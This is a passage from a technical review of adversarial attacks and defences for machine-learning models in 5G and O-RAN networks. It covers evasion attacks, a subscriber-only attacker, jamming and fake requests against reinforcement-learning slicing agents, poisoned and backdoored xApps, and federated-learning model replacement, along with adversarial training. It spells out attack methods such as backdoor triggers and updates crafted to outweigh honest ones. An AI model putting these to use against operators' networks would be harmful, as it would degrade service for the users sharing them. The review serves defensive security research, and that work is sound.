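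Time is less of a constraint here. Generating tailored PGD attacks for 500 inputs took 29.75 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, an attacker could prepare about 250 in each 15-minute interval, which would be enough for a small network. But an attacker who can write to the database could also enter false data showing that the cells were nearly empty, and a model working correctly would switch them off.

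### Why the two studies disagree about distillation

Chiejina and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on another model's softened outputs, restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Adversarial training helped less with the counters and hardly at all with the spectrograms. Gajjar and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training protected the interference detector better than distillation did. Their attack needed an average input change only 0.05 larger than before to defeat distillation, but 0.16 larger to defeat adversarial training.

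Part of the difference comes from how each group did adversarial training. Both added a fixed set of attacked examples to the training data, which is simpler than generating new ones during training. Chiejina and colleagues trained at a single attack strength, ε = 0.02, and tested at strengths up to 0.1. Gajjar and colleagues trained at seven strengths from 0.02 to 0.5. They also computed their training examples on the same surrogate design as the attacker, which favours the defender.

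Gradient masking may explain the rest, because Gajjar and colleagues' attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate model and does not need the target's. The 2024 result therefore does not show that distillation made the xApp robust.

### An attacker who controls only a phone

All of these attacks require software inside the controller. An outsider normally cannot see a network model's output, as Zolotukhin, Miraghaie and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Assessing Vulnerabilities of the 5G Networks to Adversarial Examples*. *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) examines what such an outsider could still do.

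The "myopic" attacker owns one or more phones with valid subscriptions and does not break into any system. It can change how the phones behave, for example by sending extra data or reporting a false position. It can guess some of the model's inputs from published research, but it cannot see the model or its decisions, so it has to guess which disturbance would work best. It also has no reason to keep the disturbance small, as long as the network accepts the data.

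Apruzzese and colleagues tested this attacker on six models that they rebuilt from published designs and public data. Where possible, they changed the raw data, such as captured packets, then recalculated the model's inputs. This kept the inputs consistent with one another, as they would be if a real phone had changed its behaviour.

| Model's task | What the attacker changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
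| Assign slices based on traffic records | Extra packets and junk data from six devices | Strong on three devices, slight on the other three |
| Predict channel quality from other measurements | Reported signal strength, or amount of traffic | Large errors from false signal strength; none from packets or bytes alone |
| Predict channel quality from past reports | One false report a minute | Errors build up, especially if the false reports are zero |
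| Recognise modulation | Random changes to some signal samples | Severe loss of accuracy at high strength |
| Allocate power based on phones' positions | One phone's reported position | Other phones in the cell lose 3 to 20 percent of their spectral efficiency |
| Assign slices based on network indicators | Day and hour | None |

Apruzzese and colleagues count five of the six models as broken, but the harm varies widely. In the two channel-quality cases, the model makes a wrong prediction about the attacker's own phone. They argue that this still hurts the operator, because a customer with a poor connection can complain that the operator has broken its service agreement. That is a much weaker threat than disrupting other people's connections. The modulation result shows little about machine learning, because random changes to a signal amount to noise.

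The power-allocation attack is more serious. The attacker pretends to be further from the gNodeB, so the model gives its phone more power at the expense of other phones. This raises the attacker's spectral efficiency (data rate per unit of bandwidth) by about 3 percent. Making the neural network more robust would not help, because it already outputs the right allocation for the positions it receives. A conventional algorithm would probably allocate power in much the same way.

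The attack failed against the sixth model because most of that model's inputs, such as the permitted packet delay, come from the network. The attacker could change only the day and hour of its activity, and no combination of the two worked.

Distillation did not protect the model that assigns slices based on traffic records, but two defences protected the model that predicts channel quality from other measurements. Adversarial training worked against every attack tried, and removing the inputs an attacker could change stopped the attacks completely. Each reduced accuracy by about 1 percent at most, but both require the defender to predict which inputs an attacker will change.

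### Fake requests for network slices

Some proposed slicing systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulates an agent that divides 11 blocks of radio spectrum among requests from phones. Each request has a priority from 1 to 5, which is the reward the agent receives for serving it.

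The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After receiving reward r and reaching a new situation s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here α sets the learning speed, γ is the weight on future rewards, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. The agent stores its estimates in a table rather than in the deep neural network a larger system would use, so these results are only indirect evidence about deep learning.

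The attacker sends fake requests with the highest priority and uses Q-learning to decide how many blocks to ask for. If it asks for too many, the agent refuses, while if it asks for too few, real users still get served. In the main test, three phones and the attacker each sent a request in half of the time slots on average. Shi and Sagduyu also tried the attack on three allocation methods that do not learn:

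| How the gNodeB allocates blocks | Reward from real requests, no attack | Reward from real requests, under attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,783 | 523 | 71% |
| Highest immediate reward | 1,422 | 653 | 54% |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70% |
| Random | 1,318 | 483 | 63% |

The simpler methods also lose more than half of their reward, so most of the damage comes from the fake requests taking up spectrum. The learning agent also holds resources back for valuable future requests, many of which are now fake, so under attack it does worse than a method that considers only the immediate reward.

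The attacker gains little from learning. An attacker that always requested one block, without learning, reduced the reward from real requests to 614, compared with 523 for the learned attack.

An operator who monitored only the agent's total reward would see it rise from 1,783 to 2,593, because the total includes points for serving fake requests. With the number of phones increased to 50, the attack still cut the reward from real requests by 46 percent, although the attacker sent about 2 percent of all requests, assuming every phone kept the same request rate.

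Much of the damage depends on the attacker choosing the priority of its fake requests. When the fake requests had random priorities, real requests still earned 1,161. An operator could therefore limit the attack by setting priority according to the customer's subscription and ignoring the priority in the phone's request. Shi and Sagduyu did not test this.

### Jamming the agent's reward

In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) attacked a similar agent from outside by jamming some of the blocks it assigned. A jammed request earns no reward, so the agent learns from false feedback. The attacker senses which blocks are free and listens for the short messages that phones send when a transmission fails. It uses this information to train its own Q-learning agent to choose which blocks to jam.

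Without an attack, the agent earned an average reward of 3.03 per slot. An attacker that could jam up to five of the 11 blocks reduced this by 2.71 when it chose blocks using Q-learning and by 2.27 when it chose them at random. A jammer that always chose the greatest immediate damage reduced the reward by only 1.77, because the agent learned to work around its predictable behaviour.

Shi and colleagues also report that the damage continued after the jamming stopped, and that the agent took 2,038 slots, or about half a second, to recover. Their measure exaggerates this because it averages the reward over the previous 1,000 slots, so even an agent that recovered instantly would need 1,000 slots to appear normal. Over that time, the shortfall in the average would shrink steadily from 2.71 to zero and add up to about ½ × 1,000 × 2.71 = 1,355, compared with the published total of 1,410. Nearly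 all of the reported after-effect could therefore come from rewards lost during the attack that are still included in the average.

They tested several defences:

- The agent stops updating its table when its average reward falls by 10 percent.
- The agent chooses at random among good actions, so that the attacker finds it harder to predict.
- Phones send misleading failure messages, so that the attacker misjudges which jamming worked.

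Combining all three worked best in most cases. In a smaller test with five blocks, the combination reduced the total shortfall from 418 to 321 when the attacker could jam two blocks, but increased it from 253 to 267 when the attacker could jam only one. Freezing the table also stops the agent from learning to avoid a predictable jammer. It would not stop the fake-request attack, because that attack raises the agent's total reward and would not trigger the freeze.

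### How realistic the attackers are

The white-box xApp is the least realistic attacker because it must get into the controller, obtain the target's parameters and have permission to change the target's input. Gajjar and colleagues' attacker does not need the parameters, but it must still get into the controller, have permission to change the input and have access to the target's decisions. The researchers gave their malicious xApps access to the shared data, so their tests show what happens when access control fails, but not how likely it is to fail.

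Someone with permission only to read data can also do harm. Gajjar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an authorised outside customer subscribed to the controller's network analytics and passed them to a jammer, which used them to choose when to transmit. It did about as much damage as an always-on jammer but used much less energy.

The attacks from a phone need the least access. Apruzzese and colleagues interviewed several operators, who agreed that the researchers' attacks were feasible. A jammer does not even need a subscription, but it has to sense and jam blocks within slots of 0.23 milliseconds.

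### Protecting the controller and its data

O-RAN's security rules already restrict much of the access a malicious xApp would need. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the operator gives each application a signed certificate, and the controller checks the software package for tampering. An application must prove its identity before using the shared database, and its role determines which data it can use. If only the processing service can write spectrograms, a malicious xApp cannot carry out any of the three attacks on the interference detector, even if the model is fragile.

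These rules work only if operators apply them correctly. Gajjar and colleagues warn that a role may allow an application to write data when it only needs to read it. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) cites tests in which policy servers in open-source controllers often lacked support for standard encryption and authorisation protocols.

Signing the data would add a second barrier. If the processing service signed each spectrogram along with the time of measurement, the xApp could reject altered or old ones. This would stop both adversarial changes and replays, but it would add some computation to each loop. Signing would not help if the malicious application prepared the data. Gajjar and colleagues describe an rApp whose legitimate job is to process measurements for others, so its false values would have a valid signature.

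Vetting can miss such applications because a signature on a package does not show that the code is harmless. Gajjar and colleagues note that malicious code can stay inactive during the initial checks and that most controllers do not monitor what applications do afterwards. Models are also hard to inspect. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), operators increasingly obtain trained xApp models from outside suppliers because training them is expensive.

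*rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes checking the integrity of applications while they run, and its prototype adds only milliseconds. This could catch an application altered after approval, but would probably miss one that was malicious from the start, because its code would still match the approved version. Watching for unusual behaviour could help catch such applications, but *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) finds that existing security xApps mostly look for threats from phones, not from other applications in the controller.

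As with uploaded training data, authentication does not stop a legitimate phone from sending false values, so the operator has to check whether the values are plausible, for instance by comparing a phone's reported position with the network's own measurements. Apruzzese and colleagues caution that such checks require substantial resources and may add enough delay to cancel out the benefit of using machine learning.

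## Poisoned training data and federated learning

Radio conditions change after a model goes into service. New buildings block signal paths, people buy phones with different hardware, and traffic moves around a city. Operators therefore need to retrain network models on recent data from the cells where the models run. Anyone who can influence that data can influence the next version of the model without breaking into the current one.

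A poisoning attacker has more time than an evasion attacker because it does not have to reach the model's input within milliseconds, and the damage remains after the attacker leaves. But the attacker has to wait for the operator to retrain the model, and usually cannot check the result. The phone owner in *Wild Networks* could also poison the training data, and *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) describes a larger version of the threat, in which a botnet of compromised phones sends false measurements to O-RAN's controllers.

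O-RAN's rules limit this threat somewhat. Developers must train a model offline before deployment and may train it online only to fine-tune it (Lacava, Maxenti et al., *How to Poison an xApp*, 2025). The offline training data still come from real networks, but engineers have time to inspect them.

### False readings and false labels

An outsider could poison the radar detector in the shared band by radio, because a missing acknowledgement can change the labels the detector is trained on. In the scheme that Sagduyu and colleagues describe, if the detector reports an idle channel and the gNodeB transmits but receives no acknowledgement, the system treats the report as an error, stores the readings with a corrected label, and later retrains the detector on them.

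An attacker can corrupt either half of that record. If it jams the data transmission, the readings come from a quiet channel but the label becomes "busy". After training on enough of these records, the detector will report "busy" on free channels even when the attacker is silent. If the attacker transmits during sensing instead, the readings no longer match the true state of the channel. Sagduyu and colleagues state that both methods significantly reduce throughput after retraining, but they give no figures for the 5G scenario.

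The first kind of damage could sustain itself, because a missing acknowledgement can only follow a transmission, and a detector that wrongly reports "busy" prevents the transmissions that would reveal its error.

Outlier detection is the usual defence. One version calculates the median of a measurement and the median distance from it, then flags samples that lie many times that distance away. This may catch readings that the attacker's own signal has raised, but it will not catch jammed data, because those readings are genuine and only the label is false. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists filters that could help, such as comparing each sample with its neighbours or with a trusted clean dataset. The trusted dataset is safer, since an attacker who jams often enough can make false labels the majority among similar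 samples.

Losada and colleagues tested a defence that splits the training data into 15 parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, without trying to detect poisoned samples. With 20 percent of the data poisoned, accuracy stayed above 80 percent, although some of the errors the attacker intended remained. Using more parts reduced those errors but also lowered accuracy, because each model had less training data. The test used a standard set of 50,000 training images, not network data. Voting protects best when only a few samples are poisoned, since each can affect only one model, but with 20 percent poisoned, each part would contain more than 600 poisoned samples.

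### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor's trigger can be as simple as a small phase shift. In an example from Sagduyu and colleagues, the attacker rotates the phase of a few training signals by a fixed angle φ, so that each sample r becomes r·e^(jφ), and changes their labels to one of its choosing. The rotation doesn't change the signals' strength. A model trained on them learns to associate the rotation with the false label. The attacker can later transmit with the same rotation to get that label, while the model still classifies clean signals correctly.

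A receiver that uses pilots to correct the phase rotation caused by the radio channel would also remove this trigger if the attacker rotated the whole transmission, including the pilots.

A defender can look for the trigger by checking what the poisoned samples have in common. Within the chosen label, these samples tend to form a cluster separate from the genuine examples. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest finding that cluster with a clustering algorithm or the median-distance test, then deleting or relabelling the samples in it. This requires the training data, which an operator who buys a finished model may not have.

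### A backdoored xApp

Lacava and colleagues studied this supply problem using an xApp that divides 50 blocks of spectrum among three slices. They trained it on a public dataset of 35.5 million observations from an emulated network. The backdoor was meant to make the xApp give the slice for ordinary mobile broadband only three blocks, the fewest that slice can get under any of the 21 available allocations.

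The study compared TrojDRL, which changes the agent's reward by a fixed amount when the trigger is present, with SleeperNets, which adjusts the change after each training episode, based on the outcome. The first trigger set the number of connected users to 19 and the phone's report of its spare transmit power to 15. The second set three traffic measurements to impossible negative values.

| Share of training observations poisoned | SleeperNets, first trigger | SleeperNets, second trigger |
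|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

The percentages show how often the trigger produced the chosen action. TrojDRL never reached 1 percent. Lacava and colleagues suggest that SleeperNets may have failed at 25 percent because the agent learned to disregard such heavily altered measurements, or because it started choosing three blocks all the time, at which point the attack stopped adding triggers. An operator would probably reject an xApp that always starved one slice.

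They did not report accuracy on clean inputs, but in a live test the xApp behaved normally at first, giving the slice about 30 blocks. After they sent the trigger, it usually gave the slice three blocks, and the user's throughput fell by 87 percent on average.

The simulated attacker was the xApp's supplier, with full control of training. An outsider would find it much harder to poison 1 percent of the observations, or about 355,000, and would also have to influence the rewards. The attacker also needs a way to send the trigger, which in these tests meant changing data on its way to the xApp.

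A simple input check might have caught both triggers. The negative values are impossible, and 19 and 15, though within the normal ranges, never occur in the original dataset. A more careful attacker would choose a rare combination of values that do occur.

### Cleaning the input of a model nobody can inspect

*ORAN-DEFEND* offers a defence for operators who can neither retrain an xApp nor look inside it. The xApp takes in 160 numbers, made up of eight measurements over 20 time steps. The defender records clean telemetry, finds the 20 directions in which it varies most, and removes everything else from each new input. If s is the clean input measured from its average, Δ the trigger and P the projection onto those directions, then

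P(s + Δ) = Ps + PΔ.

The trigger disappears completely if PΔ = 0. In the main test, this defence recovered all the performance lost to four kinds of backdoor. But the test used triggers designed to lie entirely outside the 20 directions, so the projection was mathematically guaranteed to remove them.

They then tried triggers that imitate poor radio conditions, with lower data rates and more errors. They also tested an autoencoder trained to rebuild clean telemetry. The table shows how much of the lost performance each defence recovered.

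| Backdoor method | Projection | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| SleeperNets | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| BadRL | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The autoencoder did much better, but the attacker had not designed the trigger to get past it. The autoencoder might also smooth away the signs of a real fault, which would keep the xApp from responding. The projection depends on clean calibration data. When a tenth of that data contained triggers of the second kind, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9 percent to zero.

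TrojDRL succeeded every time here, although it almost always failed in Lacava and colleagues' tests. This xApp had only two possible actions, and the attacker poisoned every step of half the training episodes. A backdoor's success therefore depends heavily on the task and on the attacker's control over training.

### One false update among ten

In federated learning, each phone or base station trains its own copy of the model, and a server averages the updates. Researchers have proposed this for both O-RAN controllers and the analytics function in the 5G core. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) recommends federated learning where privacy rules or commercial interests prevent data sharing.

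The server cannot see the data behind an update, and a plain average gives it no protection. Take one parameter and ten participants. Nine honest ones propose changes of

0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2,

which add up to 9. The tenth wants the average to be −1, so it sends −19, because (9 − 19) / 10 = −1. A single participant can move the average as far as it likes by scaling up its update. *BackFed* (2025), a set of standard tests for federated backdoors, calls this model replacement when the attacker uses it to substitute its own backdoored model for the shared one.

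Taking the median or a trimmed mean almost eliminates the attack's effect. The median of ten values is the average of the fifth and sixth in order, which here is 1.0. A trimmed mean discards the extremes before averaging. Without the lowest value, −19, and the highest, 1.2, the other eight average 0.975.

A third method, Krum, adds up the distances from each complete update to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. It would not choose −19 here. But an attacker who knows the rule can try to craft an update that Krum will choose, and *Bypassing Krum* (2026) presents a backdoor attack designed to do this.

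### Why honest cells can look like attackers

The nine honest values above are close together, which is unrealistic for a mobile network. A cell beside a stadium, one on a motorway and one in a quiet suburb see different traffic and different channels, so their updates differ too. Suppose the honest changes are instead

−2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2.5, 3 and 4.

They still add up to 9, but now an attacker can send −2 without standing out. The table compares this with an attacker who hides at the bottom of the first group by sending 0.8. Without an attacker, all three methods give 1.0 in both groups.

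| Honest updates | Attacker sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | −19 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Similar | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.975 |
| Varied | −2 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

An attacker hiding among similar updates shifts the trimmed mean by 0.025. Among varied updates, the attacker shifts it by 0.375, which is 15 times as much and slightly more than the shift in the plain mean. The attacker can repeat this in every round. A stricter filter would remove the stadium cell's update along with the attacker's, and the shared model would then learn less about crowds.

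Differences between participants' data also help attackers who work together. Honest participants' updates then point in different directions and partly cancel out, while the attackers' updates all push the model the same way. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) finds that attackers therefore need fewer compromised participants to plant a backdoor.

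### Tests on 5G traffic and sleeping cells

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) tested several aggregation methods on traffic from a 5G testbed. Ten participants with unequal data trained a model to tell normal traffic from attacks, and seven of the ten were malicious. Some reversed their labels, while others sent noise, inverted updates, or updates that planted a backdoor. The paper measured accuracy on test records without the backdoor trigger.

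| Aggregation method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 22.9% |
| Krum | 23.7% |
| Plain mean | 47.3% |
| Median | 71.2% |
| Bulyan (selection like Krum's, then trimming) | 96.2% |
| Hybrid reputation | 98.7% |

The hybrid method gives less weight to updates far from the centre of the group and keeps a reputation score for each participant, so repeat offenders lose influence. Without the reputation score, accuracy fell to 84.8 percent.

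These results are weak evidence for choosing a method. The median and trimmed mean assume an honest majority, which this test did not have. The hybrid method's reference point is a kind of median, so it has the same limit. The hybrid method may have succeeded because attackers using different techniques did not form a group of their own. Some of the statistics also conflict. Sheikhi and colleagues call every improvement significant, but their table gives a p-value of 0.66 for the comparison with Krum. The trimmed mean's published precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 46 percent, twice the figure reported. They also did not report how often the backdoors worked, and their model was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network.

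Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, simulated a task in which honest differences matter more. Small base stations learn when to sleep to save power, and a larger station averages their models. In one attack, a compromised station trains its model θ to minimise

−L(θ) + ω‖θ − θ_global‖²,

where L is the normal training loss and ω sets how closely the false model must resemble the shared one. This makes the decisions bad while keeping the parameters inconspicuous. A second attack uses a GAN to generate false parameters that look like honest ones. The attacks reduced network performance by 34 and 77 percent.

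Their first defence trains an autoencoder on the updates that seem most reliable and rejects any update with an above-average reconstruction error. At least one update nearly always has an above-average error, so this rule will exclude honest stations even when nobody is attacking. The defence also worked less well against the two stealthy attacks.

In the second defence, each station keeps its own model beside a copy of the shared one and compares their decisions on its own recent data, without trying to identify attackers. If the decisions differ too much, the station stops learning from the shared copy. This restored performance to about 95 percent of the level without an attack, but a station may also reject useful information from a cell unlike its own. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how often an attack can cause a wrong decision, but they assume that each station's own data are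 enough to learn the best action, in which case the station would have little need for federated learning.

Federated learning without a central server is also vulnerable to poisoned data. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulated vehicles that exchange models directly with their neighbours, and false labels at some vehicles gradually corrupted the models of others several links away. When the attacker reversed all the labels at the 70 vehicles with the best models, average accuracy fell to 53 percent, about the same as guessing. A real attacker might not know which vehicles have the best models.

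Privacy protection can make false updates harder to find. Perin and colleagues note that updates can reveal information about the training data, which is a reason to encrypt them. But a server needs to compare individual updates to compute a median or apply Krum. Some systems measure the similarity of updates while they are still encrypted, although computing on encrypted data often takes considerably more processing.

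## Adversarial training, worked through on power allocation

Like poisoning, adversarial training changes the data from which a model learns, but it makes the model stronger: the engineer attacks the model while it learns and teaches it the correct output for each attacked input. Mądry and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

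The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the disturbance δ, within the limit S, that causes the largest loss. The outer part is ordinary training, except that the engineer picks the parameters θ to reduce the loss at that worst disturbance. The average is over the training examples.

A linear model shows what this does. Suppose the model predicts w·x, and the attacker can change each input value by at most ε. The most harmful change gives every value the sign that adds to the error, so the largest possible error is

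|w·x − y| + ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The first term is the error on the clean input, and the second grows with the size of the weights. When ε is small, training mainly removes weights that contribute little, so accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. When ε is large enough, the best solution is to set every weight to zero. The model's output is then the same for every input, so no attacker can change it, but the model is useless.

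Deep networks have no such formula, so engineers alternate between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training inputs with their correct outputs.
2. Hold θ fixed and run a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a harmful δ for each input.
3. Hold each δ fixed and take one ordinary training step on x + δ, often mixed with clean inputs.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new disturbances against the updated model.

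PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the finished model comes without a guarantee.

### Cost and choices

Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a 40-step attack takes roughly 41 times as much computing as ordinary training. But the finished network is no larger and runs as fast as before, which matters in a gNodeB that has only microseconds for some decisions.

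A version that needs less computation generates all the attacked examples once, from an already trained model. This adds about 40 passes through the data in total, instead of 40 for every training pass. But these examples target the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have others. The alternating training used for CSI feedback reduces this problem by updating the attack as the networks learn.

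The engineer also has to choose the attack, its budget and the share of clean data. A one-step attack is cheapest, but early image experiments found that models trained on it remained vulnerable to attacks with more steps. The budget should match what a real attacker could do, since a larger one can cost accuracy. Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, write the mix of clean and attacked data as

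L_total = λ · L_clean + (1 − λ) · L_attacked,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0, the model learns only from attacked inputs.

### A network that turns positions into powers

Researchers have published both an attack and a defense for downlink power allocation, a 5G task. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson attacked an openly available neural network in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (2021), and they applied adversarial training to it in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (2022).

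The simulated network has four square cells, each 250 metres wide. Each cell has a gNodeB with 100 antennas, which shares at most 500 milliwatts among five users. More power for one user improves that user's signal but adds interference for the others. For user k in cell j, the ratio of signal to interference and noise is

γ_jk = ρ_jk a_jk / (Σ ρ_li b_lijk + σ²).

Here ρ_jk is the user's power, a_jk is the gain of the user's own channel, and σ² is the noise. Each b is the gain on a signal meant for user i in cell l that reaches this user as interference, and the sum runs over all 20 users. The goal is to maximise the product of the 20 ratios without exceeding 500 milliwatts in any cell. The product protects weak users because one ratio near zero would make it small.

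Conventional software can solve this problem, but it may not finish before the users have moved, and it needs information about every user's channel. The neural network needs only the positions of the 20 users, given as two coordinates each (40 numbers in all), and outputs the five powers for one cell and their total. It was trained on 329,000 examples that conventional software had solved.

Manoj and colleagues tested a small network with 6,981 parameters and a larger, more accurate one with 202,373. They also tested two ways of forming beams. Maximum-ratio (MR) beamforming sends each signal as strongly as possible towards its user, while multicell minimum mean-square error (M-MMSE) beamforming also accounts for interference.

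### Moving every user by a few centimetres

The phones find their positions by satellite and report them to a central unit. The attacker knows the neural network and the true positions, and can change every reported coordinate by up to ε metres, for instance by sending false satellite-navigation signals near the phones. Manoj and colleagues limited ε to half a metre. Satellite positions are often wrong by a couple of metres, so they reasoned that a gNodeB could not detect such small changes.

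Because the network outputs powers instead of class labels, an attack is defined as successful if a cell's total predicted power exceeds 500 milliwatts. The attack follows the gradient of that total. With M-MMSE beamforming and ε at 0.2, which moves each user by 28 centimetres, PGD succeeded 58 percent of the time against the small network and 91 percent against the larger one. The summary of the 2022 study gives a maximum of 85 percent, but its detailed results for the larger network reach 96 percent.

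Such small shifts matter because their effects add up across the 40 coordinates. If the predicted total is 480 milliwatts and each shift can change it by 1 milliwatt, an attacker who picks every sign correctly raises it to 520, while random signs typically change it by only about 6.

The success rate does not measure how far the total exceeds the limit, so 501 milliwatts counts the same as 800. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation* (Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues, 2021) notes that the M-MMSE networks' totals are usually closer to the limit before an attack, which makes them easier to push over it. Some of the high success rates may therefore reflect small overshoots.

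The undefended network would also exceed the limit at times without an attacker. With M-MMSE beamforming, random position shifts of 28 centimetres pushed the larger network over the limit 8 percent of the time in the 2021 study and 18 percent in the 2022 study. Ordinary satellite positioning errors are several times as large.

The attack assumes more control than a real attacker would probably have. It computes a separate set of 40 false coordinates for each cell, but the central unit would presumably use the same reports for all four cells, so one set would have to work for all of them. The attacker must also alter the reports of all 20 users. An attacker with a single phone controls only two of the 40 coordinates, but can falsify them by far more than half a metre, as in Apruzzese and colleagues' test on power allocation.

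The larger network was easier to attack with PGD even though it was more accurate. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) compared five model designs on four datasets and similarly found that simple designs withstood attacks better than high-capacity ones.

### Attacks without the positions or the model

An attacker could locate phones precisely by impersonating parts of the network and asking them for measurement reports, but Millán Santos and colleagues consider this step unreasonably complex. They instead computed one fixed list of 40 shifts to add to any set of positions. Their better method finds the sign of each shift by applying Sadeghi and Larsson's principal component analysis to the gradients of the total power for 1,500 training examples. Every shift has size ε.

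These universal attacks succeeded against the small network up to 60 percent of the time when the attacker knew the network, and up to 40 percent when the attacker computed them on the larger network as a surrogate. The tests used shifts of up to one metre per coordinate, compared with at most half a metre in the other two studies.

These figures are somewhat optimistic for the attacker, for two reasons. Millán Santos and colleagues ran each method about 50 times and kept the list that caused the most failures. If they counted failures on the target network, a black-box attacker could not make the same selection. The attacker also has to know each phone's position in the input, or the chosen signs end up on the wrong coordinates.

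Attacks tailored to each set of positions transferred better from the small network to the larger one than the reverse. Those computed on the larger network succeeded against the small one less than 10 percent of the time, hardly better than random shifts. Those computed on the small network succeeded against the larger one about 45 percent of the time with MR beamforming and ε at 0.3, compared with less than 15 percent for random shifts. With M-MMSE beamforming, the success rate in the same test was 11 percent in 2021 and 20 to 30 percent in 2022. Manoj and colleagues say they would need more models and repeated runs to draw a general conclusion.

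### Why rescaling the output is not enough

A gNodeB does not have to accept an impossible total. It can scale all the powers in the cell by the same factor:

rescaled power = attacked power × (correct total / attacked total).

The published formula uses the total of the correct allocation. A live network would not know that total, so the gNodeB would probably scale to the 500 milliwatt limit instead.

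Rescaling corrects the total but not the way it is divided. Suppose the correct powers are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 milliwatts, and the attack changes the last two to 240 and 320. The total is now 800, so the gNodeB multiplies everything by 0.625:

| User | Correct power | Attacked | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 240 | 150 |
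| 5 | 140 | 320 | 200 |

The cell is back within its limit, but the first three users have lost more than a third of their power.

To measure the effect on data rates, Manoj and colleagues reversed the attack so that it lowered each cell's total power. They tested the small network with MR beamforming and ε at 0.5. The attack reduced the median of the users' combined rate by about a tenth, from about 50 bits per second per hertz to about 45. This loss is far smaller than the complete collapse that the researchers associate with an impossible total power.

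Rescaling alone recovered part of the loss. Adding adversarial training reduced the remaining loss to only about 1 bit per second per hertz. Adversarial training caused no observed loss of performance when there was no attack.

The combined remedy was tested only against the one-step attack, which targets the total power, and rescaling directly corrects that total. An attacker who knew about the rescaling would try to distort the users' shares instead, and the study does not test this. On the undefended network, PGD was only slightly stronger than the one-step attack, possibly because its published settings of 40 steps of 0.01 metres let it move each coordinate by at most 0.4 metres, while the one-step attack used the full 0.5.

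### Training on the attacked positions

To make the network robust, Manoj and colleagues used the version of adversarial training that takes less computation. They trained a standard network, ran PGD against it on every training example, and then trained a new network on the attacked positions, with the original, correct powers as the target outputs. They ended training when the error on a separate set of attacked examples stopped falling, because training for too long can make a network less robust to new attacks.

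They then attacked the repaired networks directly, using their parameters. The table shows how often the predicted total exceeded the limit.

| Network and beamforming | ε | Random shifts, before | PGD, before | Strongest attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, M-MMSE | 0.2 | under 5% | 58% | up to 13% |
| Larger, M-MMSE | 0.2 | 18% | 91% | up to 25% |
| Small, MR | 0.3 | under 2% | 48% | under 1.5% |
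| Larger, MR | 0.3 | 15% | 96% | up to 18% |

Random shifts of the same size no longer pushed any of the repaired networks over the limit. The larger network improved most in absolute terms but was still easier to attack.

Multi-step attacks succeeded much more often than the one-step attack. Against the repaired larger network with M-MMSE beamforming, the one-step attack succeeded 8 percent of the time and multi-step attacks 20 to 25 percent. With MR beamforming, the figures were 3.7 percent and 12 to 18 percent. The extra steps helped, which is somewhat reassuring because they often do not under gradient masking. Attacks with several random starting points, or attacks transferred from another model, would be a stronger check.

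The published procedure omits the ε used to generate the training examples, so it is unclear whether the tests stayed within the limit the networks had trained for. It also departs from the min-max problem because the attack maximises total power, while training fits each user's power to its correct value. The attack therefore does not search for the largest errors in individual users' power.

It is plausible that adversarial training did not worsen performance on clean inputs for this task. Moving a user by 30 centimetres in a 250-metre cell hardly changes the best allocation, so the correct output for an attacked input is nearly the same as for the clean one. As in the linear model with a small ε, the network mostly loses unnecessary sensitivity. This would also explain why training against attacks that raise the total helped against one that lowers it, assuming the researchers used the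 same adversarially trained network in both tests.

### A second case: beam prediction

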